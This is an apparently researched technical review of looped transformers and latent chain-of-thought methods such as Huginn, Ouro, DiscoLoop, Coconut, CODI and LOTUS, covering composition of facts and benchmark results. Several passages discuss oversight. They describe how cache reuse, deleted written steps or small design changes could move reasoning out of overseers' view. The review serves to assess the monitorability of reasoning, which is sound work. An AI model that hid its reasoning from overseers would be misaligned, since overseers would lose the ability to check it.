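Geiping and colleagues named their looped model Huginn, after a raven in Norse mythology whose name means "thought". With its two opening layers, four repeating middle layers and two closing layers, it chooses each token in these steps:

1. The opening layers process the text once and produce a vector for each token. Call these vectors e.
2. The model fills a second set of vectors, the state s₀, with random numbers.
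3. The middle layers combine e with the current state to produce a new state, sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), where R stands for the repeated block. This step happens r times.
4. The closing layers turn the last state, sᵣ, into a probability for every possible next token.

The middle layers receive e on every loop. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which improves a guess in many small steps and uses the data at each one. If the layers received the text only at the start, their result would depend only on the starting state. Making that state random helps for a similar reason, since it encourages the model to settle on the same result wherever it begins.

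Some looped models repeat their whole stack of layers, with no separate opening and closing layers. The Ouro models, from Zhu and colleagues, repeat the stack four times. The smaller has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers, so each token passes through 96 or 192 layers.

A developer must choose the number of loops both for training and for use. Geiping and colleagues repeatedly drew a new number at random while training Huginn, so that the model would later work with different numbers of loops. The average was 32, with most draws below that and a few far above it. Training normally works backwards through the whole computation to find how each parameter contributed to an error, which takes a lot of memory when there are many loops. Huginn's training went back through only the last eight loops.

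In use, Huginn can run a fixed number of loops or stop when another loop hardly changes its predicted probabilities. Under the second rule, it ran 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school maths.

Ouro has a small added component, called an exit gate, that is trained to give a probability of stopping after each loop. The model stops once the combined probability passes a threshold. Suppose the gate gives 10% after the first loop, 30% after the second and 60% after the third. The combined probability is 10% after one loop, 1 − (0.9 × 0.7) = 37% after two, and 1 − (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 75% after three. With a threshold of 70%, the model stops after the third loop.

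Without a correction, the gate would end up always using every loop, because the loops it selects most get more training and so improve further. Zhu and colleagues reward the gate for spreading its choices, and later train it separately to continue only when another loop would noticeably improve the prediction. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the smaller Ouro model scored about 66% with an average of 2.5 loops and 67% with all four.

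Looped models differ in whether the block receives the number of the current loop. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a design that supplies it at every step. Geiping and colleagues tried this and found that their models no longer benefited from running more loops than they had been trained with.

Loops also make training fragile. Huginn's first training run failed because each loop mixed the positions together until the model had the same vector for every token. In the second run, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. The third run worked, after Geiping and colleagues changed how the layers rescale their vectors and made each weight update smaller. Ouro started with eight loops, but its training error kept jumping, so Zhu and colleagues cut the number to four.

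### One copy of a fact for both lookups

Suppose a looped model has to answer "Zinedine, friend, birthday" in a single forward pass. The first loop produces a vector for Zinedine's friend Thierry at the word "friend", perhaps above the layers that store Thierry's birthday.

In the second loop, the vector for Thierry starts at the bottom of the stack. Attention carries it to the word "birthday", and the layers that learned Thierry's birthday from ordinary sentences can look it up, so it no longer matters which layers store which fact. A longer chain needs more loops, or a block with enough layers to do several lookups in one loop.

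All this assumes that the second loop can use what the first one produced. When Thierry's name is in the text, the bottom layer receives the name's embedding, a vector that is the same every time. In the second loop, it receives the vector the top layer produced in the first. Both vectors may represent Thierry but be too different for the same layers to handle.

### Facts that training never combined

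In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small looped models from scratch. They used the kind of data that Wang and colleagues had used to study grokking, in which 5% of the atomic facts appeared only on their own, never combined with other facts. The model was a block of four layers that ran one, two, four or eight times. They initialized the block to pass its input through unchanged, which kept training stable over many loops.

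Without loops, the four-layer model failed completely on questions that combined held-out facts. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as four layers looped twice, stayed at zero accuracy however long it trained. With two loops, the four-layer model began to get these questions right. Its accuracy levelled off after about 7,000 passes through the training data, compared with about 2,000 with four loops. The four-loop model also needed less time overall, although each pass took more computation.

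The looped models learned in three stages. They first memorised the training data, then learned to handle new combinations of practised facts. They started to answer questions about held-out facts only once they were nearly perfect at those combinations. A developer who stopped training at either of the first two stages would conclude that looping had not made composition general.

Kohli and colleagues also checked how the models reached their answers. They corrupted the first part of a question, restored the original vector at the word corresponding to "friend", and measured how much this recovered the right answer. In the looped model, restoring the vector at any layer of the first loop helped. In the ordinary eight-layer model, the bridge entity of a held-out question became readable only from layer 7, which left almost no layers for a second lookup. These results closely fit the account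 of late lookup.

This is a substantial result, because every ordinary model in the previous section failed when both facts were held out. But the experiment held out individual facts rather than whole entities. Each entity had 20 facts on average, and only about one of them was left out of the composed training examples. If Thierry's birthday was held out, the model was probably still trained on composed questions about his employer, which also required passing Thierry from one loop to the next.

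### Longer chains from extra loops

In a second experiment, Kohli and colleagues tested whether a model could follow longer chains than any in its training data. They used 200 entities and 10 relations. The curriculum began with two-hop questions and added questions one hop longer each time the model got 95% of new questions right.

More loops in training let the models learn longer chains. The model with six loops learned chains of up to 13 hops, and the model with eight loops learned chains of up to 16. Neither could handle longer chains with the same number of loops as in training. But when Kohli and colleagues ran extra loops at test time, the six-loop model reached 17 hops and the eight-loop model 24. This worked only for models trained with more than four loops. Ordinary models with 8, 16 or 24 layers learned shorter chains than looped models of the same depth, and never handled chains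 longer than those in their training.

Part of the eight-loop model's lead came from training on longer chains. When every model trained on chains of up to 12 hops, the six-loop model reached 14 hops and the eight-loop model reached 19. A model whose loop count varied randomly between two and eight also reached 19. When Kohli and colleagues let the curriculum continue, this model learned longer chains than any model with a fixed loop count, so varying the count seems better.

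The amount of training data suggests that the models learned a general procedure. In the ordinary models that Yao and colleagues studied, each extra hop required ten times as many training questions, unless a curriculum reduced the number. Kohli and colleagues used 15,000 questions for every length, although there are 2 × 10¹⁸ possible 16-hop questions. The model with a varying number of loops took more than 1.3 million training updates to master chains of up to four hops, but then learned chains of up to 19 hops with very few more updates. A version that had learned 20 hops reached over 90% accuracy after 50 updates on 21-hop questions alone.

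An earlier version of this experiment misleadingly suggested that models trained on chains of up to 40 hops could handle 80. When Kohli and colleagues replaced individual vectors inside the model, they found that the answer depended mostly on the last few relations in the question. In that dataset, two people could have the same closest friend, so chains with different starting points tended to merge, and the model could guess the end without following the whole chain. The researchers then rebuilt the data so that no two people shared a friend, a teacher or any other relation, and the lower figures come from this version.

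Running too many loops reduces accuracy, a problem known as overthinking. Kohli and colleagues measured the margin between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the nearest wrong one. The margin grew with each loop up to a peak, then shrank. Longer chains had lower peaks, so they had less margin to lose. Going beyond 15 loops didn't improve the model with a varying number of loops, though its margin shrank more slowly than the other models' did. Supplying the text again on every loop, as Huginn does, didn't solve the problem.

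Huginn's rule ends the looping when the predictions stop changing. It often stopped these models too early, because a prediction can stay steady while the model is still unsure. Kohli and colleagues got better results by also requiring the model to be confident in one answer.

These successes depended on the choice of starting parameters. With a more usual choice, five runs of the same five-loop model varied widely. Two were stable, but only one of them could use extra loops to solve longer chains. The other three could do so to varying degrees, but lost accuracy from overthinking. The experiment on longer chains used only facts the model had been trained to combine, so it doesn't show that a looped model can follow a long chain of held-out facts.

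### A bridge entity in the wrong form

*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, in which the held-out entities never appeared in any composed training example. The researchers invented two separate groups of 500 entities with the same 50 relations. Training included all 5,000 atomic facts about each group, but its 10,000 composed questions were only about the first group. This test would hold out every composed fact involving Thierry, not only Thierry's birthday. Karmim and colleagues had divided their invented people in the same way.

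A plain looped model with two loops learned its training data perfectly. It answered 71.1% of new questions about the first group correctly, but only 8.3% of those about the second. Fu and colleagues also read the model's predictions after one loop, which were right for all the atomic facts but only 8.8% of the composed training questions. The second loop was therefore composing facts as intended, rather than just recalling memorised answers, but it did so unreliably.

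After the first loop, the model gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 100% in both groups, so that loop didn't cause the failure. But the vector at that position pointed in a rather different direction from the bridge entity's embedding. Their cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle) was 0.33 for the first group and 0.27 for the second. The model had found Thierry, but the vector representing Thierry was unlike the bottom layers' usual input.

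To test whether this mismatch caused the failures, Fu and colleagues changed one vector between the two loops, without any further training. They found the token that the vector most strongly predicted and mixed in its embedding:

new vector = (1 − α) × old vector + α × embedding of the predicted token

Accuracy on the second group rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with α at 0.1, and accuracy in both groups came close to 100% with α at about 0.5. The second loop could evidently retrieve the held-out fact once it received the bridge entity in the usual form.

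This is stronger evidence than Biran and colleagues' experiment, which moved late vectors to earlier layers, because Fu and colleagues applied one rule to every question and used the model's own prediction of the bridge entity. However, they did have to know at which word it would appear.

Their remedy, DiscoLoop, builds a similar correction into the model and applies it at every word. Between loops, the model works out which tokens it would predict at each position and adds a blend of their embeddings to the vector already there:

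input to next loop = h + α × norm(Σ pᵥwᵥ)

Here h is the vector from the last loop, pᵥ is the probability of token v, wᵥ is that token's embedding, and "norm" rescales the blend to a standard size. If the model assigns Thierry a probability of 90% and Lilian 10%, the blend is 0.9 times Thierry's embedding plus 0.1 times Lilian's. The strength α can be fixed, or the model can learn to vary it from word to word.

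In effect, the model passes the intermediate name from one loop to the next, much as in the proof that loops can simulate written steps. It also keeps the original vector, so the next loop receives more than the name. The table shows the results on two-hop questions.

| Model | New questions about the first group | Questions about the held-out group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same computation | below 20% | about 0% |
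| Plain loop | 71.1% | 8.3% |
| Plain loop, corrected between loops | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| DiscoLoop | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

DiscoLoop also learned quickly, passing 80% on both kinds of question soon after 500 passes through the training data. Meanwhile, its accuracy on the composed training questions after a single loop fell towards zero. The model had memorised these answers early in training, and it now relied on the second loop to work them out.

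The advantage was larger on longer questions. With three loops and training on both two-hop and three-hop questions, DiscoLoop got about 90% of held-out two-hop questions right and 65% of three-hop ones. The plain loop got about 5% of the two-hop questions right and almost none of the three-hop ones.

DiscoLoop also worked when Fu and colleagues wrote the facts as English sentences. It got about 95% of held-out questions right, even when the question named the second relation first, as in "Who is the wife of the teacher of Finley?" The plain loop got about 90% of new questions about the first group right but still failed on the second group. The sentences followed fixed templates, so this test is only slightly closer to ordinary language.

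Plain loops did much better in the experiments by Kohli and colleagues, probably for several reasons. Their models had practised almost every entity as a bridge, while Fu and colleagues' models had practised only half. Kohli and colleagues' data also contained about seven composed facts for each practised atomic fact, compared with two in Fu and colleagues' data. Fu and colleagues trained for 3,000 passes, while Kohli and colleagues' two-loop model needed about 7,000 to level off, so more training might have raised the 8.3%. No experiment has separated these effects.

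Fu and colleagues also tried the remedy on ordinary text. They trained three models of 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens, each making four passes through the same layers. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5% on seven standard tests, compared with 49.3% for a plain loop and 49.8% for a model that passed on only the blend of embeddings. These differences are small, and the tests cover general reading, reasoning and knowledge, so the results don't show whether DiscoLoop composes held-out facts after ordinary pre-training.

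### What loops add to Huginn and Ouro

Huginn depends heavily on its loops. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it scored between 35% and 42% with 32 loops and zero with one. The range reflects how strictly the test extracted the answer. A model that has learned to work with many loops will do badly with one. Geiping and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a version without loops that had the same number of parameters. After 180 billion tokens of training each, the looped model scored 9% and the other 2%. The looped model did far more computation per token, however, so the comparison doesn't show that looping is better than adding layers.

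Loops helped less with remembering facts. When Huginn answered elementary science questions, supplying a relevant fact raised its score from 38% to 49%, close to the score of a better-trained ordinary model. Geiping and colleagues conclude that Huginn can reason about facts but has memorised fewer of them.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar advantage for reasoning in small models related to Ouro. In one test, models evaluated nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 without written steps. On expressions with up to 24 operations, an ordinary 12-layer model got 34.8% right, while a three-layer model looped four times, which uses the same amount of computation, got 92.2%. This shows loops can support many steps of unwritten calculation, but the models had practised combining the arithmetic rules throughout training.

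The Ouro models do well for their size. The smaller one scored 78.9% on GSM8K, compared with 72.9% for an ordinary Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The two models were trained on different text, and Ouro's later training contained a lot of maths, so looping may account for only part of the difference. Four loops also take about four times as much computation as one pass through the same layers.

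The table shows how two Ouro models performed with different numbers of loops. Both were trained with four loops, except in an early stage that used eight. The smaller model answered the multiple-choice exam directly. The larger one had extra training on worked solutions and wrote out its reasoning on the competition maths.

| Loops in use | Multiple-choice exam (MMLU), smaller model | Competition maths (AIME 2024), larger model |
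|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 70.3% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 64.7% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 56.3% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 39.0% |

Overthinking therefore also occurs in models trained on ordinary text. It hurt performance much more on the maths, possibly because an error in a long written solution affects everything after it. A developer can't make Ouro reason longer without written steps just by running more loops. Huginn tolerates extra loops better, perhaps because its training varied the number widely.

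Latency and memory use also limit looping. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each extra loop lengthens the time to generate every token by one full pass through the repeated layers. Each extra loop also adds another set of entries to the KV cache, which can make looped models impractical on devices with little memory.

Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro can discard all but the last loop's entries while it is writing. This cuts that memory to a quarter and leaves its GSM8K score almost unchanged, at 78.9%. When Ouro kept only the first loop's entries, the score fell to 18.7%.

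The saving has a drawback for oversight. The first loop on each new token now reads what the fourth loop stored for earlier tokens, which lets hidden computation grow longer with every token. Ouro wasn't trained this way, so it probably hasn't learned to pass long reasoning through the cache. But the result shows that developers have a practical reason to adopt this arrangement and lose little by doing so.

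### Huginn without written steps

Huginn got its best maths scores in tests where it wrote out its working. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, tested whether its loops could replace that written working. They told the model to give only the final answer and showed it examples that did the same. On GSM8K, it got 3.1% right with four loops and 4.9% with 32. Increasing the number to 256 brought no further improvement.

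With written steps, Lu and colleagues report scores for Huginn of 24.9% under strict marking and 38.1% under lenient marking. These match the figures that Geiping and colleagues report for a test without worked examples. With eight worked examples, Huginn scored 34.8% under strict marking and 42.1% under lenient marking. These higher scores are the closer comparison, because Lu and colleagues also gave eight examples in their test of direct answers, and they widen the gap between written steps and direct answers. Even under strict marking, written steps raised the score about sevenfold.

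Lu and colleagues then looked for signs of step-by-step reasoning inside the loops, using simple arithmetic such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. Huginn got only 19% of these questions right. From the questions it answered correctly, the researchers selected 67 in which the intermediate result and the final answer were different single digits, and tracked how highly the model ranked each number after every loop. If Huginn worked in steps, the 6 should have risen first and the 7 later. Instead, both rose together in the first few loops, and the final answer generally ranked higher. In most examples the two swapped places around the sixth loop, which might mean the model was checking its answer against the intermediate result.

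This is weak evidence against step-by-step reasoning, because the tools for reading Huginn's states were unreliable. One method converts a state directly into predicted words, and another runs it through the closing layers first. The direct method produced numbers on the first layer of the repeated block, but words like "friendships" and "impulse" on the last layer, where the other method produced numbers. Huginn may also have memorized the answers to such easy sums. Lu and colleagues say hidden step-by-step reasoning could still be present in a form their tools can't detect.

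The low GSM8K scores are better evidence, at least about Huginn. Its loops seem to improve each step it writes but can't replace the steps. This may be because its training included a lot of worked maths, which teaches a model to predict the next line of a solution, and nothing specifically rewarded it for skipping to the answer. A looped model trained to imitate written reasoning internally might do better, as the next section discusses.

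### From small models to language models

In small models, looping can make composition general, even for entities that never appeared in a composed example, provided each loop outputs its result in a form the next loop can use. But these models trained on little besides the task, often for thousands of passes through the same data. A large language model trains on most facts far fewer times, in varied wording, and may never reach the late stage of training at which the small models generalized to held-out compositions.

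The standard tests of Huginn and Ouro can't show whether looped layers make composition general, because nobody knows which facts appeared together in the models' training text. A better experiment would teach a looped model, and an ordinary model with the same depth and training, the invented chains that Balesni and colleagues used, then ask both for direct answers. If the looped model did well on chains it had never seen combined, late lookup would be the main obstacle in large models too. If it stayed at chance, the next step would be to check the form of the bridge entity, using Fu and colleagues' correction between loops.

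The results also complicate the proposal to limit loops. Fu and colleagues' plain model and DiscoLoop both looped twice, but the plain model got 8% of held-out questions right and DiscoLoop got nearly all of them right. Even the version of DiscoLoop that learns how much to blend in adds only 1,025 parameters to a model with vectors of 1,024 numbers. A developer could make a change like this without adding loops, and the model's reported depth would hardly change. Overseers would therefore need to test directly what a looped model can do without written steps, as well as count its loops.

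## Whether continuous thoughts can replace written steps

Huginn's loops couldn't replace its written steps, perhaps because nothing in its training taught it to answer without them. Other researchers have tried to teach this directly, starting with written reasoning and training a model to need less and less of it. With the earliest methods, the model eventually answers at once. Later ones give it continuous thoughts in place of written tokens. On short maths problems, the best of these methods match written reasoning in very small models but fall behind in larger ones. A looped design from June 2026 nearly closes the gap at 3 billion parameters.

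### Deleting the working token by token

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced a curriculum called stepwise internalisation. One of its examples is 12 × 34, which in long multiplication is 48 + 360 = 408. The model writes each number backwards, so its working is "8 4 + 0 6 3" and its answer is "8 0 4".

The model first learns to write all of this. The researchers then delete the first token of the working and train the model to go straight from the question to "4 + 0 6 3" and the answer. Next they delete the "4", and so on until only the answer is left. If x is the question, y the answer and z₁ to zₘ the working, then after s deletions training minimises

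−log P(zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, y | x)

At each stage, the model has to do only slightly more of the calculation internally. But each deletion abruptly changes what the model has to predict, which made training unstable. Deng and colleagues stabilised training by resetting the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, after each deletion. They also deleted a few extra tokens about 2% of the time, so that the model encountered the next stage early.

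With this method, GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers without writing out any steps and got 99% right. The written steps for these problems take 246 tokens. When trained only on questions and answers, the same model got 29% right with four-digit numbers and none with nine-digit ones.

The length of a written chain is therefore a poor guide to how much a model needs it. GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, so it must be doing much of the multiplication in parallel.

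With 11-digit numbers, the model could no longer do all the working internally. Deleting only some of the written steps still gave over 70% accuracy, at four times the speed of writing them all out. A developer could do the same on other tasks, and because the steps are deleted from the beginning, an overseer would then see only the end of the reasoning.

On the word problems in GSM8K, models did much better with written steps than after stepwise internalisation. GPT-2 Small got 41% right with written steps and 30% after internalisation. Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, got 68% and 51%. The method hardly helped Microsoft's Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Phi-3 scored 31% after internalisation, compared with 28% after training on answers alone and 74% with written steps.

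### Coconut and its training sequence

After stepwise internalisation, the model has only the layers of a single forward pass to work with before it begins its answer. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) keeps the curriculum but replaces each deleted step with extra passes that produce no text. Its method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), feeds the last layer's output vector directly back in as the next input. The model does this a fixed number of times, between markers that open and close the hidden reasoning, and then resumes writing.

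Suppose a model has to work out how long Carmen needs for 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus, if each crossword takes her 10 minutes and each sudoku takes 5. The written solution has three steps. During training, one continuous thought replaces each step that is deleted.

| Stage | What follows the question | Where the loss applies | Forward passes per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10×3=30, 5×8=40, 30+40=70, answer 70 | All three steps and the answer | 1 |
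| 1 | Thought 1, 5×8=40, 30+40=70, answer 70 | Last two steps and the answer | 2 |
| 2 | Thoughts 1 and 2, 30+40=70, answer 70 | Last step and the answer | 3 |
| 3 | Thoughts 1, 2 and 3, answer 70 | The answer | 4 |

The loss, which measures the model's error, doesn't apply to the question or the thoughts. Training rewards the first thought only for helping the model predict later text, so the thought doesn't have to represent "10×3=30". Hao and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the model may find a better way to represent a step than the words people use.

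The last column of the table shows why training is slow. In ordinary training, the whole solution already exists as text, so the model can learn from every token in a single pass. A continuous thought doesn't exist until the model computes it, and each thought after the first needs the previous one as input. With n thoughts, the model therefore needs n passes to produce them and one more to predict the remaining text, so a chain of 1,000 thoughts would take 1,001 passes for each training example. Caching earlier results avoids repeating work, but each pass still has to wait for the one before.

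Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GSM8K, with two continuous thoughts for each deleted step, and on two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories: ProntoQA and the harder ProsQA, which they created to require more planning. A puzzle might state, among many distracting facts, that Tom is a terpus, that every terpus is a brimpus and that every brimpus is a lempus, and then ask whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-2 models trained in different ways.

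| Training and reasoning | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the curriculum | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| The same curriculum without thoughts | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |

On maths, Coconut recovered about two-thirds of the benefit of written steps. The continuous thoughts clearly contributed, since a model trained on the same curriculum without them did much worse. On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points, but the model without thoughts did nearly as well. Deleting written steps during training seems to have taught the model to solve these puzzles, which is consistent with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's finding that equal training data removes most of the advantage of latent steps.

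Dilgren and Wiegreffe repeated the comparison in a larger model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. It solved 95.2% of the ProsQA puzzles with written reasoning and 97.6% with Coconut, so most of Coconut's earlier advantage came from GPT-2 being bad at writing out these solutions. On GSM8K, the larger model got 59.4% right with written steps, 35.7% with Coconut and 30.1% when trained on answers alone. Another team had reported 45.3% for Coconut in this setting, so the method is sensitive to how researchers train it, but both Coconut scores are far below the score with written steps.

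Hao and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. Compared with training on answers alone, Coconut with one thought per step raised GSM8K accuracy from 26.0% to 31.7% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 42.2% to 43.6% in an 8-billion-parameter one. They suggest that switching to reasoning in vectors is harder for models with more language training.

### CODI and the state before the answer

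*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attributes Coconut's weakness to training in stages. If a model forgets something or learns a thought badly at one stage, the error carries over into the next. *CODI* instead trains a single model, without stages, to solve each problem with written steps and with six continuous thoughts at the same time. Training makes the continuous version more like the written one.

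In the written run, the model reads the question and the worked steps, followed by "The answer is:". In the latent run, it reads the question, produces six thoughts, and then reads the same phrase. The colon at the end is the last position before the answer, so in the written run its vectors should already reflect the reasoning. CODI compares the two runs at the colon in every layer. Training minimises

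α × (error in the written run) + β × (error in the latent run) + γ × (difference at the colon)

where α, β and γ set the weight of each part. The difference is the average distance between the two sets of vectors, after some rescaling. It changes only the latent run, so the written run can't make the task easier by moving towards the latent one.

The written run leaves out the last step of the solution, which in Carmen's problem is "30+40=70" and contains the answer. With that step included, the model could copy the 70 without its vectors reflecting any of the reasoning. Including it lowered CODI's accuracy in GPT-2 from 43.7% to 31.7%. When Shen and colleagues removed the comparison at the colon, accuracy fell to 24.5%. Without it, the model still learned to reason in writing but treated hidden reasoning as a separate task.

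In GPT-2, CODI almost matched written steps, which scored 44.1%. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, CODI scored 55.6% and written steps scored 61.6%. Stepwise internalisation scored only 19.0% in the Llama model, well below the 30.9% for training on answers alone.

CODI still has to produce its thoughts one after another during training. Shen and colleagues also point out that the error signal reaches the first thought only after passing back through all the later ones. They expect this difficulty to get worse on problems that need longer chains. Accuracy peaked at six thoughts and fell when they added more.

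### The gap above one billion parameters

Fan, Svete and Lee say in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) that no earlier latent method matches written reasoning on maths in models with more than a billion parameters, and that the gap grows with model size. They cite *SIM-CoT* (2025) for the growing gap. That paper adds a second network to methods like Coconut and CODI during training. The network has to write out each original written step from the corresponding continuous thought, so every thought gets its own target.

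Their own GSM8K results show the trend. LOTUS, in the last row, is their looped method.

| Method | GPT-2, 124 million | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.7% | 58.4% | 71.5% |
| Answers only | 19.1% | 28.8% | 38.3% |
| CODI | 42.0% | 52.7% | 60.8% |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 42.6% | 56.1% | 62.3% |
| LOTUS | 44.1% | 57.3% | 70.0% |

CODI's accuracy rises with model size, but accuracy with written steps rises faster. CODI trails written steps by less than one percentage point in GPT-2, about six points in the 1-billion-parameter model and almost 11 in the 3-billion-parameter model. It achieves 97% of the improvement that written steps bring over answers alone in GPT-2, and 68% in the largest model.

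This is good evidence about CODI, but it covers only three sizes, two model families and one kind of problem. The gap for stepwise internalisation was 11 points in GPT-2 Small, 43 in Phi-3 and 17 in the larger Mistral model, so it doesn't grow steadily with size. Continuous thoughts have probably lagged behind written steps in larger models so far, but the evidence is too limited to predict how they would do in a model hundreds of times larger.

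Developers also can't improve results simply by adding more continuous thoughts. When Hao and colleagues used three thoughts for each deleted step, the training error jumped and accuracy fell slightly. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that the thoughts in both Coconut and CODI become nearly identical as their number grows, so extra ones add little. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) reports a similar collapse and responds by using vectors only as a training aid, so the finished model reasons in ordinary text.

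### Looping with a target for every token

Fan and colleagues think earlier methods have two faults. The model has to produce its thoughts one at a time, and training doesn't specify what each thought should contain as precisely as a written solution specifies each next token. LOTUS addresses both faults by running the whole model in a loop over a large block of blank positions.

In the Llama models, the question is followed by 150 blanks, arranged as six groups of 25. Each group stands for one step of the solution. Fan and colleagues chose six because 99% of GSM8K solutions have no more than six steps. The model processes all the blanks together, adds the resulting vectors to the original blank inputs, and runs again:

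new vectors = model(blank inputs + old vectors)

The model repeats this for six loops. During training, it must then predict one token of the written solution at each position. For Carmen's problem, the first group of positions must produce "10×3=30", the second "5×8=40" and the third "30+40=70", all at the same time. The error in these predictions is added to the usual error on the answer. The third group needs results that the first two are still computing, and the loops give those results time to reach it.

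In use, LOTUS passes these vectors to one more run of the model, which writes the answer. It never turns them into text. It runs six loops instead of one pass per written token. Raising the number of blanks from 6 to 300 added only 30 milliseconds, because a chip can process them in parallel.

In the 3-billion-parameter model, LOTUS came within 1.5 points of written steps. Adding CODI's comparison at the colon brought it within one point, at 70.6%. LOTUS spent 133 milliseconds reasoning per problem, compared with 339 for written steps. Fan and colleagues also trained both versions on solutions in full sentences, which take much longer to write. LOTUS then got 68.1% and written reasoning 68.4%, but LOTUS reasoned for 141 milliseconds per problem, compared with 964 for written reasoning.

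Accuracy depends on both the loops and the targets for the steps. With the loops but no targets, accuracy was 63.3%, already slightly better than CODI with SIM-CoT, and the targets added nearly seven points. A version trained with four loops scored 52.6%, and one trained with two scored 14.6%, much worse than a model that answers directly. Running a seventh loop after training with six brought no benefit.

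LOTUS also averaged higher than written reasoning across three other sets of maths problems, 63.9% to 62.1%. This is limited evidence, because the advantage came from two sets of simple problems. On GSM-Hard, which puts larger numbers into GSM8K problems, written steps stayed ahead, 17% to 16%. CODI with SIM-CoT also beat written steps on the three-set average, despite being nine points behind on GSM8K.

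The more serious limitation is that the written reasoning in the comparison was short. The written version of the model had learned to produce a few short equations, about 25 tokens in all, whereas reasoning models write thousands of tokens, in which they try approaches, find mistakes and start again. LOTUS uses a number of groups fixed in advance, and falls back on writing when a solution has more steps than groups. Fan and colleagues haven't tested it outside maths.

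GSM8K questions state nearly all the facts needed to answer them. A model that has learned to skip written arithmetic might still need to write "Thierry" before it can give the birthday of Zinedine's closest friend, because it has to recall both the friend's name and the friend's birthday from its parameters. LOTUS might help, since a later loop could use the name found by an earlier one to look up the birthday, but the maths results don't show that it does.

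### Results since LOTUS

The most direct follow-up, *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026), moves from maths to programming. It trains LLoCoT from Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. A separate network first compresses each written chain of thought into 64 vectors. LLoCoT learns to predict all 64 from the question alone, refines them over two loops, and then writes its code. It averaged 63.6% on four programming tests, compared with 63.2% for Qwen3-1.7B trained to reason in writing.

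The tests behind this apparent parity in a second field hardly needed the reasoning. A model trained to write the code straight away averaged 62.7%, only half a point less than with written reasoning, so a latent method can match written reasoning here without improving the code much. The number of loops also made little difference. In a simpler version of LLoCoT, one loop gave 62.9%, three gave 63.2%, and eight gave 61.7%. LLoCoT starts its answer 36 times sooner, but overall throughput rose by only 9.2%, presumably because it still has to write the code one token at a time.

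*CoTS* (2026) reports latent reasoning that outperforms standard written chains of thought in two models above a billion parameters, averaging 81.5% in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and 86.8% in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The method requires no training. At each reasoning step, it adjusts how far the model commits to one token or keeps a blend of several. The model therefore still draws on what it learned from written text, and CoTS isn't a compressed replacement for the chain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count this kind of blend as readable, but Redwood Research would not.

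LOTUS needs little enough compute to train that others can build on it. *SwiftLoop* (2026) describes retraining a version of it on two data-centre chips, which took about 45 hours for the 1-billion-parameter model and 96 hours for the 3-billion-parameter one.

### Learning without written examples

All the methods that delete or compress written steps need written steps to begin with. When Hao and colleagues skipped the curriculum and trained Coconut on questions and answers alone, it did no better than a model with no thoughts on any of their three tests, and far worse on ProntoQA. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) proposes a different curriculum that gets a model to develop its own intermediate vectors.

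This dependence matters because leading reasoning models improve through reinforcement learning as well as by imitating written solutions. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to continuous thoughts because they involve no randomness. Early attempts with blended tokens did worse than training with written ones, according to *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026).

Adding randomness also makes it harder to decide which thoughts to reward, because whether a single answer is right doesn't reliably show whether the thought behind it was good. *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) proposes holding a thought fixed, generating several answers from it and using their average reward as the thought's score. This gives a fairer estimate but takes more computation for each thought.

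Some evidence suggests that latent reasoning has unused potential. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) compared Coconut with written reasoning over 100 varied attempts at each problem. Coconut's rate of getting at least one attempt right was more than 20% higher, but it was up to 3–4% less accurate when judged by its most common answer across the attempts. Reinforcement learning can sometimes raise accuracy by strengthening occasional successes, though the comparison doesn't show that it would do so for Coconut.

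### What parity would change for developers

If continuous thoughts remain less accurate than written steps, developers have a commercial reason to keep written reasoning, whatever they think about oversight. Until 2026, continuous thoughts mostly did prove less accurate in larger models. A company that replaced written steps with Coconut or CODI would have got faster answers but more mistakes, and few customers with difficult problems would want that.

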